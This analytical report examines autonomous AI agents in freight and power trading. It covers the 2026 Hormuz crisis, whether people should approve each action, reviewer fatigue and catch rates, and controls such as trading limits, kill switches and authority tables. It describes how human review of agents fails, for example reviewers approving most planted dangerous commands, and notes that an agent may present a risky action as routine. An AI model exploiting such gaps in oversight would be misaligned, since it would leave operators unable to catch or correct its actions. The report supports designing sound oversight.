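C.H. Robinson, the largest freight broker in the United States, makes some of the strongest claims for agents that act alone. In Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026), its chief executive says an agent now answers every customer's request for a quote in 31 seconds. Employees used to answer about 60% of requests and could take up to 20 minutes. The company has since extended its agents to sea freight, air freight and customs work. Sea freight quotes that once took up to three days now take two to three minutes, and the agents have produced more than 80,000 quotes, according to ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026).

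C.H. Robinson's closest example to rerouting involves missed pickups, when a lorry fails to collect goods that were meant to share its space with other customers' freight. The company says its agents track down these shipments and work out how to keep them moving (C.H. Robinson, 2026). It also says that hundreds of agents are "autonomously performing millions of real-world shipping tasks". That total includes routing but also simpler work such as appointments and invoices, so it does not show how often an agent changes a route on its own.

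Delhivery, an Indian logistics company, also appears to let software act. Its transport-management system uses agents to buy freight space and to plan and carry out shipments, according to *From prediction to action*, an opinion article by Seth (2026), a professor of management practice. Seth calls the system autonomous but does not say which actions need approval.

DHL's agents have a narrower task. They help book shipments and fill in more than 70 data fields that staff used to complete by hand, and DHL reports a 40% productivity gain in one application, according to Seth. Rerouting by agents is still a prediction at DHL, whose latest report on logistics trends says they could reroute shipments around disruption, according to MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously*.

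FedEx's *Agentic AI* also lists rerouting among the things that agents can do. Its concrete example is an agent that tells customers where their orders are when they ask. This agent acts alone but doesn't change shipments. FedEx adds that most AI in logistics still needs people to interpret its output and act on it.

The Amazon systems that Seth describes mainly forecast and recommend. They predict what customers will want, and where, to help the company decide where to keep stock. Amazon's cloud business has also helped build a logistics agent in Singapore that gathers information from several systems and helps staff update shipments or change purchase orders.

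The large shipping lines describe their AI as help for employees. CMA CGM's agents help staff complete tasks and process requests faster, according to Transport and Logistics ME's *CMA CGM Group Deploys AI Across Shipping and Logistics Operations*. Maersk (2026), reporting on a customer forum it held with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says AI's near-term value lies in "governed decision support—not unchecked automation". Participants wanted AI to compare routes and suppliers so that planners could decide faster. This suggests that Maersk favors AI that recommends actions over AI that takes them, although the forum report does not cover all of the company's software.

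These companies may use more automation than they describe in public, and those that sell technology have reasons to exaggerate it. But BCG (2026) also finds that most logistics companies are at the lowest level of its scale of AI use. It describes agents that rebook freight before a customer asks as a future development.

### Randomised routes at US Transportation Command

US Transportation Command, or Transcom, moves troops and cargo for the American military. A commercial shipper usually wants the cheapest reliable route, but a military that always uses the best route makes its movements easy to predict. It can avoid this by choosing at random among several routes that are almost as good. This makes the average journey slightly longer or more expensive, but an enemy who has studied past shipments no longer knows which route the next one will take.

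In September 2026 Transcom's commander, General Randall Reed, said AI could help the command move towards "randomized push logistics", in which it sends supplies forward before units ask for them. Lawrence (2026) reports in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* that Transcom is still building the data system this would need. Reed also named scarce data and limited computing power as obstacles. Lawrence reports no shipments sent this way, so the approach still appears to be a goal.

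Transcom's existing tools generate options for commanders to consider and predict when weather or rough seas may slow a movement or require a different route, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026).

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. The strait is the only sea route into the Gulf, so carriers could not reach ports such as Jebel Ali in Dubai and had to unload the cargo elsewhere. In the Red Sea crisis that began in 2023, by contrast, ships could sail around Africa. Carriers diverted an average of 1,010 shipments a day after the closure, up from 218 before it, with a peak of 2,363 on 5 March, according to project44's *The closure of the Strait of Hormuz causes mass diversions*. An analyst at S&P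 Global (2026) said the number of ships passing through the strait had fallen by 97% by late March.

The shipping lines made the main decisions and announced them as company policy. MSC said on 3 March that it would end the voyages of all Gulf-bound shipments early, and charged $800 per container for the diversion, according to DHL. The next day, Hapag-Lloyd stopped taking bookings to and from several Gulf countries, citing operational and security constraints, S&P Global reported.

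AGL, a logistics company, had about 70 containers on MSC ships bound for the Middle East, and its president was trying to work out where they would land, according to S&P Global (2026). Maersk asked customers to choose among its three options by 25 March and to contact its staff. The emergency charge covered 14 days of storage, and each further day cost $25 per 20 feet of container. Storing an ordinary 40-foot container for 60 days would therefore have cost $5,300.

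An automated system would have struggled to keep up with these terms. An earlier notice from Maersk (2026), dated 13 March, gave a deadline of 21 March and did not mention the 72-hour rule. An agent still using that notice six days later would have had the wrong deadline and an incomplete price. The list of usable ports changed too. On Friday 13 March, Maersk was not accepting ordinary containers for Sohar in Oman but planned to take them from the following Monday. As of its 19 March notice, it still did not allow refrigerated containers there.

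Estimating when the strait would reopen was also difficult. After the United States and Iran agreed a framework deal in June, an analyst quoted by MarineLink pointed out that the strait had already been "open" twice, very briefly. Negotiations to reopen it were under way again in August, according to Arab News' *Could a US-Iran deal over Hormuz reshape global shipping* (2026). A system that treated each announcement as a reopening would have sent cargo towards the Gulf too early. Maersk kept its ships out despite a ceasefire, and shipping organisations wanted security guarantees and assurances that mines had been cleared, as gCaptain reported.

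Even the time the alternative routes would take was uncertain. Project44's *Gulf avoidance is replacing Gulf diversion* (2026) reports that by early May, import containers were spending 64.6 days at Jebel Ali and more than 19 at Nhava Sheva, a port near Mumbai that received diverted cargo. A timetable that showed two extra days at sea would have left out most of the delay, which grew as more shippers chose the same ports.

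The clearest evidence of what AI did in the crisis comes from Transcom, which rerouted aircraft and other assets through alternative ports and airfields. Reed said data systems helped the command track events and develop options faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026).

Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical staff working beside the command's operators built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One tool picked out and summarised diplomatic cables that might affect operations, including those on access to bases and limits on flying over other countries. Another summarised the past day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four or five people for hours. These figures come from Transcom's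 chief data and AI officer. The tools Vincent describes informed people and did not choose routes, though a summary that left out a new overflight restriction could still lead a planner to choose the wrong route.

There is little sign that AI agents made the rerouting decisions in commercial shipping. project44, which sells AI agents for freight and would benefit from publicising their successes, attributes the diversions to carriers and reports none made by an agent. Agents may still have handled quotes or paperwork for some of the affected cargo.

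Konrad (2026), in *The Cathedral, The Bazaar And The Hormuz Catastrophe That Never Came*, suggests that AI may nevertheless have softened the shock. He points out that American shops stayed full and that by late May the oil price had fallen a fifth from its peak, although the strait was still shut. But stored oil, other suppliers, lower demand and human planners could also explain this. Booking records showing who or what chose each new route, and how quickly, would be much better evidence.

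## Should a person approve each action?

During the Hormuz crisis, people seem to have made the rerouting decisions in commercial shipping, using software mostly for information. On power exchanges, programs already do most of the trading. Some trading firms, logistics companies and technology suppliers think waiting for approval is itself a risk, and want software to act alone more often. Cybersecurity agencies and some grid specialists want a person to approve consequential actions, because models fail in unfamiliar conditions and those failures may harm the public.

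### Why waiting for approval can be a risk

Wind and solar output can shift within minutes, and some companies told ACM that deciding every quarter-hourly trade by hand would take too many staff. Waiting for approval can also lose money. In the battery example, a ten-minute delay cost €440, and a ten-minute wait for a reviewer would cost the same.

Freight companies similarly argue that waiting for a person can lose them customers. A C.H. Robinson employee could take 20 minutes over a quote, and by then the customer may have accepted another broker's price.

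Gieger and Metzger apply the argument to disruptions, citing an estimate that these cost $86 billion in 2025. That figure does not separate the cost of slow decisions from the cost of the disruptions themselves, so it does not establish the claim, often made by supporters of autonomy, that most of the loss occurs between detecting a problem and responding to it. These supporters conclude that an early warning achieves little if the plan then waits a day for approval. Approving a route one day sooner would not have shortened the two-month stays at Jebel Ali, though it might have secured space through a less crowded port.

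Gieger and Metzger would still have people validate critical decisions, and they warn that a poorly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale. In their scheme, people check an agent's proposals at first, the company records those judgements, and the agent gains autonomy as its accuracy improves. The company has to settle the thresholds before a disruption, because there will be no time to debate them during one.

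The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) argues that a grid that reacts too slowly cannot stay stable, and that operators work in minutes whereas AI systems can detect faults, reroute power and coordinate batteries in milliseconds. This is a good reason to automate the control of equipment. Germany's fastest reserves have a 30-second limit, which already leaves no time for anyone to approve their activation. Speed is a weaker reason to exempt trading from approval, because an order that waits 30 seconds will often still be useful.

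Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, also argue that ageing equipment and the spread of small generators and batteries call for faster decisions than traditional methods can deliver. But they cite industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments, so AI may not meet that need.

A company can sometimes speed up decisions and still have a person approve each action. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning that gives operators live recommendations so that they can decide sooner. If most of the delay comes from gathering information, such recommendations can remove much of it.

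### Why some actions may need a person

The most detailed official case for human approval concerns operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and switches. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, recommend limiting AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is in the loop.

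One reason is drift, where a model becomes less accurate because it receives data unlike its training data. A change in the plant or the market can cause this without any fault in the software, and at high speed the problem may escalate before operators notice it. CISA and its partners also warn that language models can fabricate plausible answers, and conclude that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for this equipment.

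The other reason is who bears the loss. A trading company that buys 5 MWh it does not need pays for most of its own mistake. If faulty software damages a transformer or shuts down a water pump, part of the loss falls on people who never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from the faster decision. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore choose less review than the public would want.

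Even so, the guidance does not require approval of every action. Where AI only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through their existing process for approving changes. Where AI updates the control logic, CISA suggests using a safety threshold, a reading from a second sensor or a change in the equipment's state to trigger human intervention. This is closer to supervision by exception. The agencies also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly.

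This advice applies more directly to some parts of an energy company than to others. According to CISA, language models run mainly in business networks, and predictive models run closer to the machinery. A program that sells a battery's power would normally sit on the business side, while the system that charges and discharges the battery is operational technology. The sales become the battery's schedule, but a person who approves dispatch at the battery does not have to approve every order at the exchange.

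The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, mainly covers agents built on language models. It advises organisations to use these agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to classify actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether they can be reversed, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. The designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, rather than leaving that to the agent.

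The same guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person for high stakes. The agencies therefore accept automated review in some cases. They also concede that an agent's processes can run faster than people can monitor them, which is a problem for any safeguard that depends on a person watching. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice on high-impact and sensitive actions.

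In North American control rooms, decisions belong to operators certified by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid. A post on Energy Central, a forum for the power industry, argues that this should never change because nobody can fully audit a large language model or be certain that a corrected fault will not return in another form. It concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, and that NERC should not rewrite its access rules to treat agents like staff who have passed a background check and security training.

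The argument is weaker than the post claims. It hardly applies to an optimiser, because an engineer can inspect its equations. Grid companies also rely on human operators, whom nobody can fully audit, and manage that risk with training, records and restricted access. But a fault in a widely used model could appear in many control rooms at once, whereas a person's mistakes usually stay in one.

Supporters of autonomy and the security agencies agree that a person should approve some actions, but they disagree on how many. Both assume that the reviewer will notice when an action is wrong.

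### How much time review takes

If a trading company makes 3,000 order decisions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 25 hours. A freight company that makes 60 reroutings a day and spends five minutes reviewing each needs only five hours, so one person can do it and still have time for other work.

The trading company could hire more reviewers. If each manages six hours of careful work in a shift, five could cover the 25 hours. But orders arrive in bursts, which is harder to staff for. If 300 decisions come in during the hour before the evening peak, a single reviewer gets through 120 and leaves 180 waiting. Clearing those takes another 90 minutes, by which time the market for that delivery period may have closed. The company would need three reviewers for that hour, and perhaps only one for most of the night.

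A company could also ask the reviewer to work faster. At ten seconds per decision, the total review time drops to eight hours and 20 minutes, which looks manageable for staffing. However, the reviewer would barely have time to read the price, quantity and delivery time, and could not check the forecast behind them.

People can't review every message to the exchange. Nord Pool counted 200 order-book changes a second, and at 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 6,000 people working at once. A company that wants meaningful sign-off in trading has to apply it to something larger, such as the day's plan, a new strategy or a change in the program's limits.

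Having people review each freight decision is manageable on an ordinary day, but the workload jumps in a crisis. Reviewing the 2,363 diversions on the peak day of the Hormuz crisis would have taken 197 hours at five minutes each. Many companies would have shared that work, and a shipper normally has hours to decide. Still, reviewers would have been busiest when routes, prices and deadlines were changing most often, and a careful review might have taken far more than five minutes.

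### What reviewers catch

Having enough time to review an action helps only if people find the errors. Much of the recent evidence comes from programming, where AI agents write code and run commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before each command, which is close to having a person approve every action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments, in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

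The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also tested an automated check, a separate AI program that evaluates each action, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share blocked by just over half a percentage point.

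Anthropic has an interest in this result because it offers the automated check as a replacement for manual approval. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a trader whose bonus depends on the day's profit. However, low stakes do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low at the start of the session.

Approval habits outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though this is weak evidence by itself because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Stronger evidence is that many users avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands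 automatically.

Experienced users also give agents more autonomy than new users, who let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which draws on an earlier Anthropic study. Experienced users may be tired of approving each action, or they may be responding sensibly to an agent that has done well so far. These explanations are difficult to tell apart until the agent makes a serious mistake.

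Skipping review has already contributed to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. The paper attributes this to the volume of approval requests, which can reach hundreds in a session. Such reports over-represent failures, so they cannot show how often review prevented one.

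In 31 reports, some of them also among the 80, the approval request gave the user too little information. A prompt might show a short, routine-looking command that starts a script, but not what the script would do. A freight approval has the same problem if it shows the new route and its price but not the misread sentence that led to the strike forecast.

Some people miss errors even when they try hard to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but their tests could not have exposed the defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. A company therefore cannot judge how well its reviewers find defects by how busy or confident they are.

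More information does not necessarily help the person checking an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants using a standard display, which showed each of the agent's steps with summaries, missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. CISA recommends that operators ask for clear explanations of an AI system's decisions, but says it is an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial equipment.

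Reviewers often have another job as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal, grant permissions, check accuracy, judge safety and anticipate consequences, all at once. A power trader using an AI agent, for example, wants the position closed before the deadline but is also supposed to stop the order if something looks wrong.

These studies did not test people reviewing power orders or freight bookings, so their catch rates may not carry over. A planner who knows that no train leaves Rotterdam on Sunday evening may spot an error that an outsider would miss. A power trader may do worse than the programmers, because a bad order can look exactly like a good one. The finding that carries over best is that people who approve long runs of routine requests become less likely to stop a harmful one.

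### Reviewing only large or irreversible actions

Asking people to approve fewer actions can improve oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two safety programs, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends 500. The reviewer with five requests reads each one, while the reviewer with 500 reflexively approves a harmful action buried deep in the list. The second program therefore provides less oversight, even though it requests more reviews. On this account, a reviewer's attention is limited, so the company has to decide which actions to use it on.

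If the trading company sent 1% of its 3,000 daily decisions to a person, that person would review 30. They could spend five minutes on each, ten times as long as before, and finish in two and a half hours. The program would carry out the rest within technical limits on what it can do without approval.

Claude Code's users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The higher rate shows that they read the plans and are willing to refuse them, but it doesn't prove that they catch more errors, since people may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else. Although Anthropic argues for automated checks, it still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

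The difficult part is choosing which actions to send to a reviewer. The size of each order is a poor guide on its own, because small errors add up. The wind company's €450 mistake was well below any sensible approval threshold, but if its program repeated the mistake in all 96 quarter-hours of a day, the company would lose €43,200 without any order reaching a reviewer. The threshold has to apply to running totals as well as individual orders.

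Reversibility is a better guide to which actions need approval in freight than in power trading. A freight company could let the agent reserve space without approval but require approval before it asks the carrier to unload. In power trading, a company normally cannot withdraw an order once it fills, so a rule requiring approval for every irreversible order would apply to nearly all orders.

The filter can also fail. If it is too sensitive, it sends the reviewer many false alarms, which CISA warns distract operators and can cause further human error. If it is not sensitive enough, the reviewer never sees the harmful action. An agent that has misread a notice may also describe a risky action as routine, which is a good reason to have separate software do the sorting.

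### Skill and attention when review is rare

Reviewing less often reduces fatigue, but CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety information that the AI has missed. They also say that keeping people in the loop gives operators regular practice at making decisions, which better prepares them for an emergency.

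One drawback of supervision by exception is that people lose the routine work that used to give them practice. The agent handles the easy cases and passes on the difficult ones, so a freight planner may go months without rebooking an ordinary container and then receive 50 reroutings on the day a port closes. The planner then has to understand the situation, judge whether the agent's plan makes sense and perhaps make the bookings by hand.

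Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If a reviewer sees five actions a day and one in 100 is harmful, a harmful one appears about once every 20 working days. In between, the reviewer may approve 99 good actions, each of which reinforces the impression that the agent can be trusted.

CISA presents the loss of skill as a risk but gives no measurements of it. The decline in Anthropic's experiment took place within a single session, so it is evidence of fatigue from frequent requests but doesn't show what happens after months of infrequent ones. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify sending reviewers hundreds of routine orders a day. That would wear down their attention, and clicking "approve" would give them little practice in the skills needed to run a trading desk.

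Staff can practice without approving each action. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor, and writing clear procedures for when the output is wrong. A trading company could have its staff trade manually in a simulator every week, and a freight company could have planners solve an old disruption without the agent's help. Either would take some working time, which the company should subtract from what it expects automation to save.

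### What would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement is how many harmful actions reviewers stop in their own jobs, at the volume and speed they normally face. Let q be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, h the share of those that a reviewer stops, L the average loss from each, r the cost of the reviewer's time per action and d the average cost of making an action wait. Review is worth its cost when:

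q × h × L > r + d

Review therefore pays for itself only if the catch rate is at least (r + d) ÷ (q × L). The table uses invented figures, including a reviewer cost of €60 an hour. Its last row assumes that an automated check has already stopped 89% of the harmful actions, as one did in Anthropic's experiment.

| | Power order | Freight rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are harmful | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
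| Average loss from a harmful action | €2,000 | €10,000 |
| Expected loss per action without review | €10 | €200 |
| Reviewer's time | €0.50 | €5 |
| Cost of waiting | €1 | €5 |
| **Lowest catch rate at which review pays** | **15%** | **5%** |
| **The same, after an automated check** | **Never pays** | **45%** |

With these figures, reviewing power orders would save money at a 17% catch rate, which Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session, but lose money at the 5% they fell to later. Reviewing freight would break even at 5%. If an automated check came first, reviewing power orders would cost more than the remaining errors even if the reviewer caught all of them. To break even, a freight reviewer would have to catch almost half of the errors the check missed, and Anthropic's testers caught about one in 20 of those.

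The formula understates the cost of review because it leaves out good actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Its result also depends on whose losses L includes. If a harmful order cost the public nine times as much as it cost the company, including the public's losses would make L ten times higher, and reviewing power orders would pay for itself at a catch rate of 1.5%. Experiments on reviewers cannot show whether a company should have to count the public's losses.

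A company could measure h by planting harmful actions among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect, even if the reviewer approves them. It could randomly assign shifts to approval of every action, approval of exceptions only, or an automated check alone, then compare the errors stopped, the good actions rejected and the money lost to delay. About 385 planted errors under each arrangement would measure the catch rate to within five percentage points. Somewhat more would be needed if the same few people did all the reviewing. At one planted error per 100 decisions, the trading company would need 13 days for an arrangement that covers every order. The freight company, planting one in 20, would need about four months.

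Planted errors would probably make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are, because people look harder when mistakes are common. The company should therefore vary how often it plants errors and check whether reviewers catch a smaller share when errors are rarer.

Testing for loss of skill needs a longer study. Researchers at PNNL, an American national laboratory, have trained operators from four utilities in a simulated control room, where the trainer paused periodically to ask questions that measured their understanding of the situation. A similar test could compare staff who trade or rebook manually every week with staff who only handle exceptions, and repeat the comparison after six and 12 months with the AI switched off. The argument from lost skill would be much weaker if both groups coped equally well, but if the second group did worse, the company would know roughly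 how much manual practice its people need.

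## Letting agents act within preset limits

Reviewing every power order takes more time than the market allows, and people who approve long runs of routine requests miss most of the harmful ones. A third view is that people should set limits in advance and let the agent act alone within them. A company's risk managers can take a week to decide how much a battery's trading program may sell or lose in a day. Software then checks every order against those limits in milliseconds, and the program needs a person only when it reaches one.

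Montel's *Governance and risk control for algorithmic power trading* (2026), a blog post from an energy-data company, makes this case for power trading. It recommends overlapping controls, so that one can limit the damage when another fails, and a gradual rollout that starts with little money at risk. The post offers no measurements. Overlap helps only if the controls fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss one faulty order in ten and fail independently, one in 100 gets past both. If both rely on the same price feed, they may both fail when it freezes.

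### Checking each order

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches the exchange. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, describes the common ones. A volume limit rejects orders larger than a fixed maximum. A price limit rejects orders priced too far from a reference, such as the last trade. A position limit adds up what the company has bought and sold and rejects any order that would take the total past a set maximum. It should include orders still waiting in the order book, because all of them may fill.

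Suppose the company with the 10 MW, 20 MWh battery limits each order to 20 MWh. One program writes the evening's sale of 17.6 MWh in kilowatt-hours, as 17,600, and the next program reads the number as megawatt-hours. The resulting order is to sell 17,600 MWh over two hours for €1.4 million. Delivering it would take 8,800 MW, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. The volume limit rejects the order, and the company loses only the time it takes to find the fault.

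Each of these checks has a gap. A volume limit does not stop a hundred small orders that add up to a large one. A price limit may be unreliable if nobody has traded for an hour, because its reference price may be out of date. A position limit does not stop a program from buying and selling the same energy repeatedly, because its net position keeps returning to where it started.

### Limits on running totals

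The next fault produces orders that pass all three checks. The battery has sold its 17.6 MWh for 18:00 to 20:00 when the price feed for 20:00 to 22:00 freezes. The program compares the frozen price with the live price for the earlier block and calculates price gaps that no longer exist. It buys back the power it sold, sells it in the later block, then buys it back again and resells it in the earlier one. To make sure its orders are filled, it accepts slightly worse prices than it expects. Each order therefore buys at €5 per MWh more than the power is worth, or sells at €5 less, and loses €88.

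| Check | The company's limit | Order for 17,600 MWh | Each order after the feed freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20 MWh per order | Rejected | Passes, at 17.6 MWh |
| Price | Within €15 of the last trade | Passes | Passes, at €5 away |
| Position | 17.6 MWh sold in total | Would also fail | Passes |
| Order rate | 10 a minute | Passes | Passes, at two a minute |
| Cumulative loss | €2,000 a day | Nothing lost yet | Stops trading after the 23rd order |

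A cumulative loss limit compares what the company paid or received in each trade with what the power was worth, and adds up the differences. After 22 orders the total is €1,936. The 23rd takes it to €2,024, and the program stops. The limit triggers only after losses have happened, so the total can overshoot it by the loss on one order, or on several if the program has several in the market at once. The calculation needs a live price from a separate source because the frozen feed would give the wrong values.

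A check on incoming data could have prevented the whole loss. FIA recommends testing whether each price is recent and reasonably close to earlier ones, and blocking orders while someone investigates any problem. Here the feed kept sending the old price with a new timestamp, so the price passed the age check. Comparing two independent feeds would have revealed the fault.

A limit on repeated execution is cruder but needs no price data. It switches a strategy off after a set number of trades until an authorised person turns it back on. A limit of ten would have stopped the losses in the example at €880. FIA leaves the number to the trading company because some strategies legitimately repeat the same trade many times a day.

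A limit on the order rate gives people time to react. At two orders a minute, the program took more than 11 minutes to lose €2,000, whereas at ten a second it would have taken just over two seconds. FIA adds that such a limit should never block a cancellation, since a company whose program is malfunctioning needs to withdraw its orders quickly.

When a program splits an order into slices, their combined volume needs its own limit. If a fault makes the program sell eight 4 MWh slices instead of four, the company has sold 32 MWh, even though each slice passed the 20 MWh limit. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial-markets regulator, therefore tells firms to apply volume limits to the original order, to each slice and to the slices combined.

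### Correcting a learned policy

When a learned policy proposes something the battery cannot do, separate software can reject the proposal, but then the battery has no instruction. It can instead replace the proposal with the nearest permitted action:

a* = argmin ‖b − a‖², over all b in A(z)

Here a is the proposed action, z is the current situation, A(z) is the set of actions permitted in it, and a* is the action the system carries out. The formula sets a* to the permitted action b with the smallest squared distance from a. If the proposed action is already permitted, the distance is zero and the system carries it out unchanged.

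For the battery, the action can be a single number x, the energy it delivers in a quarter-hour, which is negative when it charges. With s MWh in store and efficiency η, the permitted range is:

−min(2.5, (20 − s) ÷ η) ≤ x ≤ min(2.5, η × s)

If only 1.5 MWh remains and the policy proposes to deliver 2.5, the system delivers 0.938 × 1.5, or about 1.41 MWh.

Engineers have to account for the company's delivery commitments as well as the battery's physical limits when they define the permitted set. At 16:00 the battery may hold 18.76 MWh, all of it sold for the evening, but the range above would still let the policy discharge 2.5 MWh at once. If r is the stored energy already sold, the upper bound should be min(2.5, η × (s − r)), which is zero here.

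The nearest permitted action may still be a bad one. When an action combines several numbers, such as a price and a quantity, "nearest" also depends on how many euros the engineers treat as equal to one megawatt-hour. Trimming can also hide a fault. If the software had cut the 17,600 MWh order to 17.6 MWh, the sale would have gone through and nobody would have found the unit error. It is safer to trim small excesses and reject large ones.

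### Tables of authority for freight

A freight company can set an agent's limits in a table that combines the cost of an action with how easily the company can reverse it. The invented amounts below include the cost of delay and cover all the containers affected by one disruption.

| Total cost | Company can cancel free of charge | Company can cancel for a fee | Company cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
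| Up to €5,000 | Agent acts | Agent acts and reports | Planner approves |
| €5,000 to €50,000 | Agent acts and reports | Planner approves | Manager approves |
| Over €50,000 | Planner approves | Manager approves | Director approves |

In the Hamburg strike example, the agent can reserve a place on the train under this table if the booking is free to cancel, but it needs a planner's approval to unload the container in Rotterdam. Rerouting 20 such containers would cost €100,000, including the delay, so that decision would go to a director.

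The right column can change while the agent is working. A train booking may be free to cancel until Tuesday noon and cost €500 to cancel afterwards, so the software has to check the carrier's terms and the time before each action. The cost of a delay is harder to get right. If the stock records omit that a factory will stop without the parts, the table will show a very expensive delay as a cheap one. An agent that reorders stock needs a similar control, usually a cap on its total spending.

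### Trials and gradual extension

Before giving an agent any authority, a company can run it on live data but send its orders to a simulator. Simulated trading is common among the companies ACM interviewed, and often uses real order-book data from the exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs algorithmic trading in financial markets, requires firms to keep such tests separate from their live systems and to check every year that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

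The simulated profit may be too high because no competitor reacts to the agent's orders. In freight trials, if the agent would have moved a container to a train and the planner left it on the ship, the company learns what waiting cost but not whether the train would have arrived on time.

If an agent makes no serious error in n independent decisions, its true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 300 reroutings without a serious error, the rate could be 1%, which is about one bad rerouting every two days at a company that makes 60 a day. A power-trading agent can make 3,000 decisions in a day, but it makes them all under the same weather and market conditions, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent decisions.

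In the next stage, the agent acts live within tight limits, which the company widens as the agent's record grows. Under the European Commission's regulation, a company must set limits on a new algorithm's products, venues, orders and positions before its first live trade, and these limits should be cautious. Some companies told ACM that they monitor a new algorithm closely at first and less closely as it performs well, until only the trader monitors it.

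An agent that performs well at a small size may not do so at full size. In the earlier order book, buyers bid €80 for the first 4 MW and less for the rest. An agent limited to 2 MW would always get €80 and would never encounter the drop to €77.27 that occurs when it sells 8.8 MW. Each increase in the limit is therefore a new test, as is each change to the program. ESMA recommends retesting after a firm retrains a machine-learning component or replaces a data feed, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. A policy that retrains every night could drift this way.

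### What a kill function leaves behind

A kill function stops all of a system's automated orders or actions at once. Under the European Commission's regulation, a financial trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and must know which algorithm sent each one. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) confirms that this covers every trading venue the firm uses. FIA says the function normally blocks new orders as well. A person can trigger it, or software can when a limit is reached. One company in ACM's survey has a version that stops trading when the program has gone too long without human input. Many exchanges also offer to cancel a company's unexecuted orders if its connection drops.

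The kill switch cancels only unexecuted orders. An order that has filled is a contract, and cancelling other orders doesn't change it. Suppose the battery's program is moving its sale to a later block, and someone presses the kill switch after it has sold there but before it has bought back the earlier sale. The company has now sold 35.2 MWh and can deliver only 17.6, and the switch has cancelled the buy-back order that would have corrected this. A trader has to buy 17.6 MWh by hand before the market closes. That costs €880 at €50 per MWh, compared with €2,112 if the shortfall is settled at an imbalance price of €120.

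The battery also has to keep running. If the same switch shut down dispatch, the company would deliver nothing and pay for the whole 35.2 MWh, so it needs separate switches for trading and for the equipment.

FIA notes that some kill switches still allow orders that reduce risk. Such a switch would permit the buyback if the software has an accurate record of the company's position. If that record is wrong, the software may let through orders that increase the risk. FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort. It also warns that cancelling orders after a lost connection can add to a company's risk, and recommends making that service optional.

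In freight, a kill function stops the agent from making new bookings and sending messages, but containers already at sea keep moving and carriers still charge for confirmed bookings. The worst moment to stop is halfway through a rerouting. If the agent has told the carrier to unload in Rotterdam but has not yet booked the train, the container will end up on the quay with no onward transport. A freight kill function should list unfinished reroutings so that planners can complete or reverse each one.

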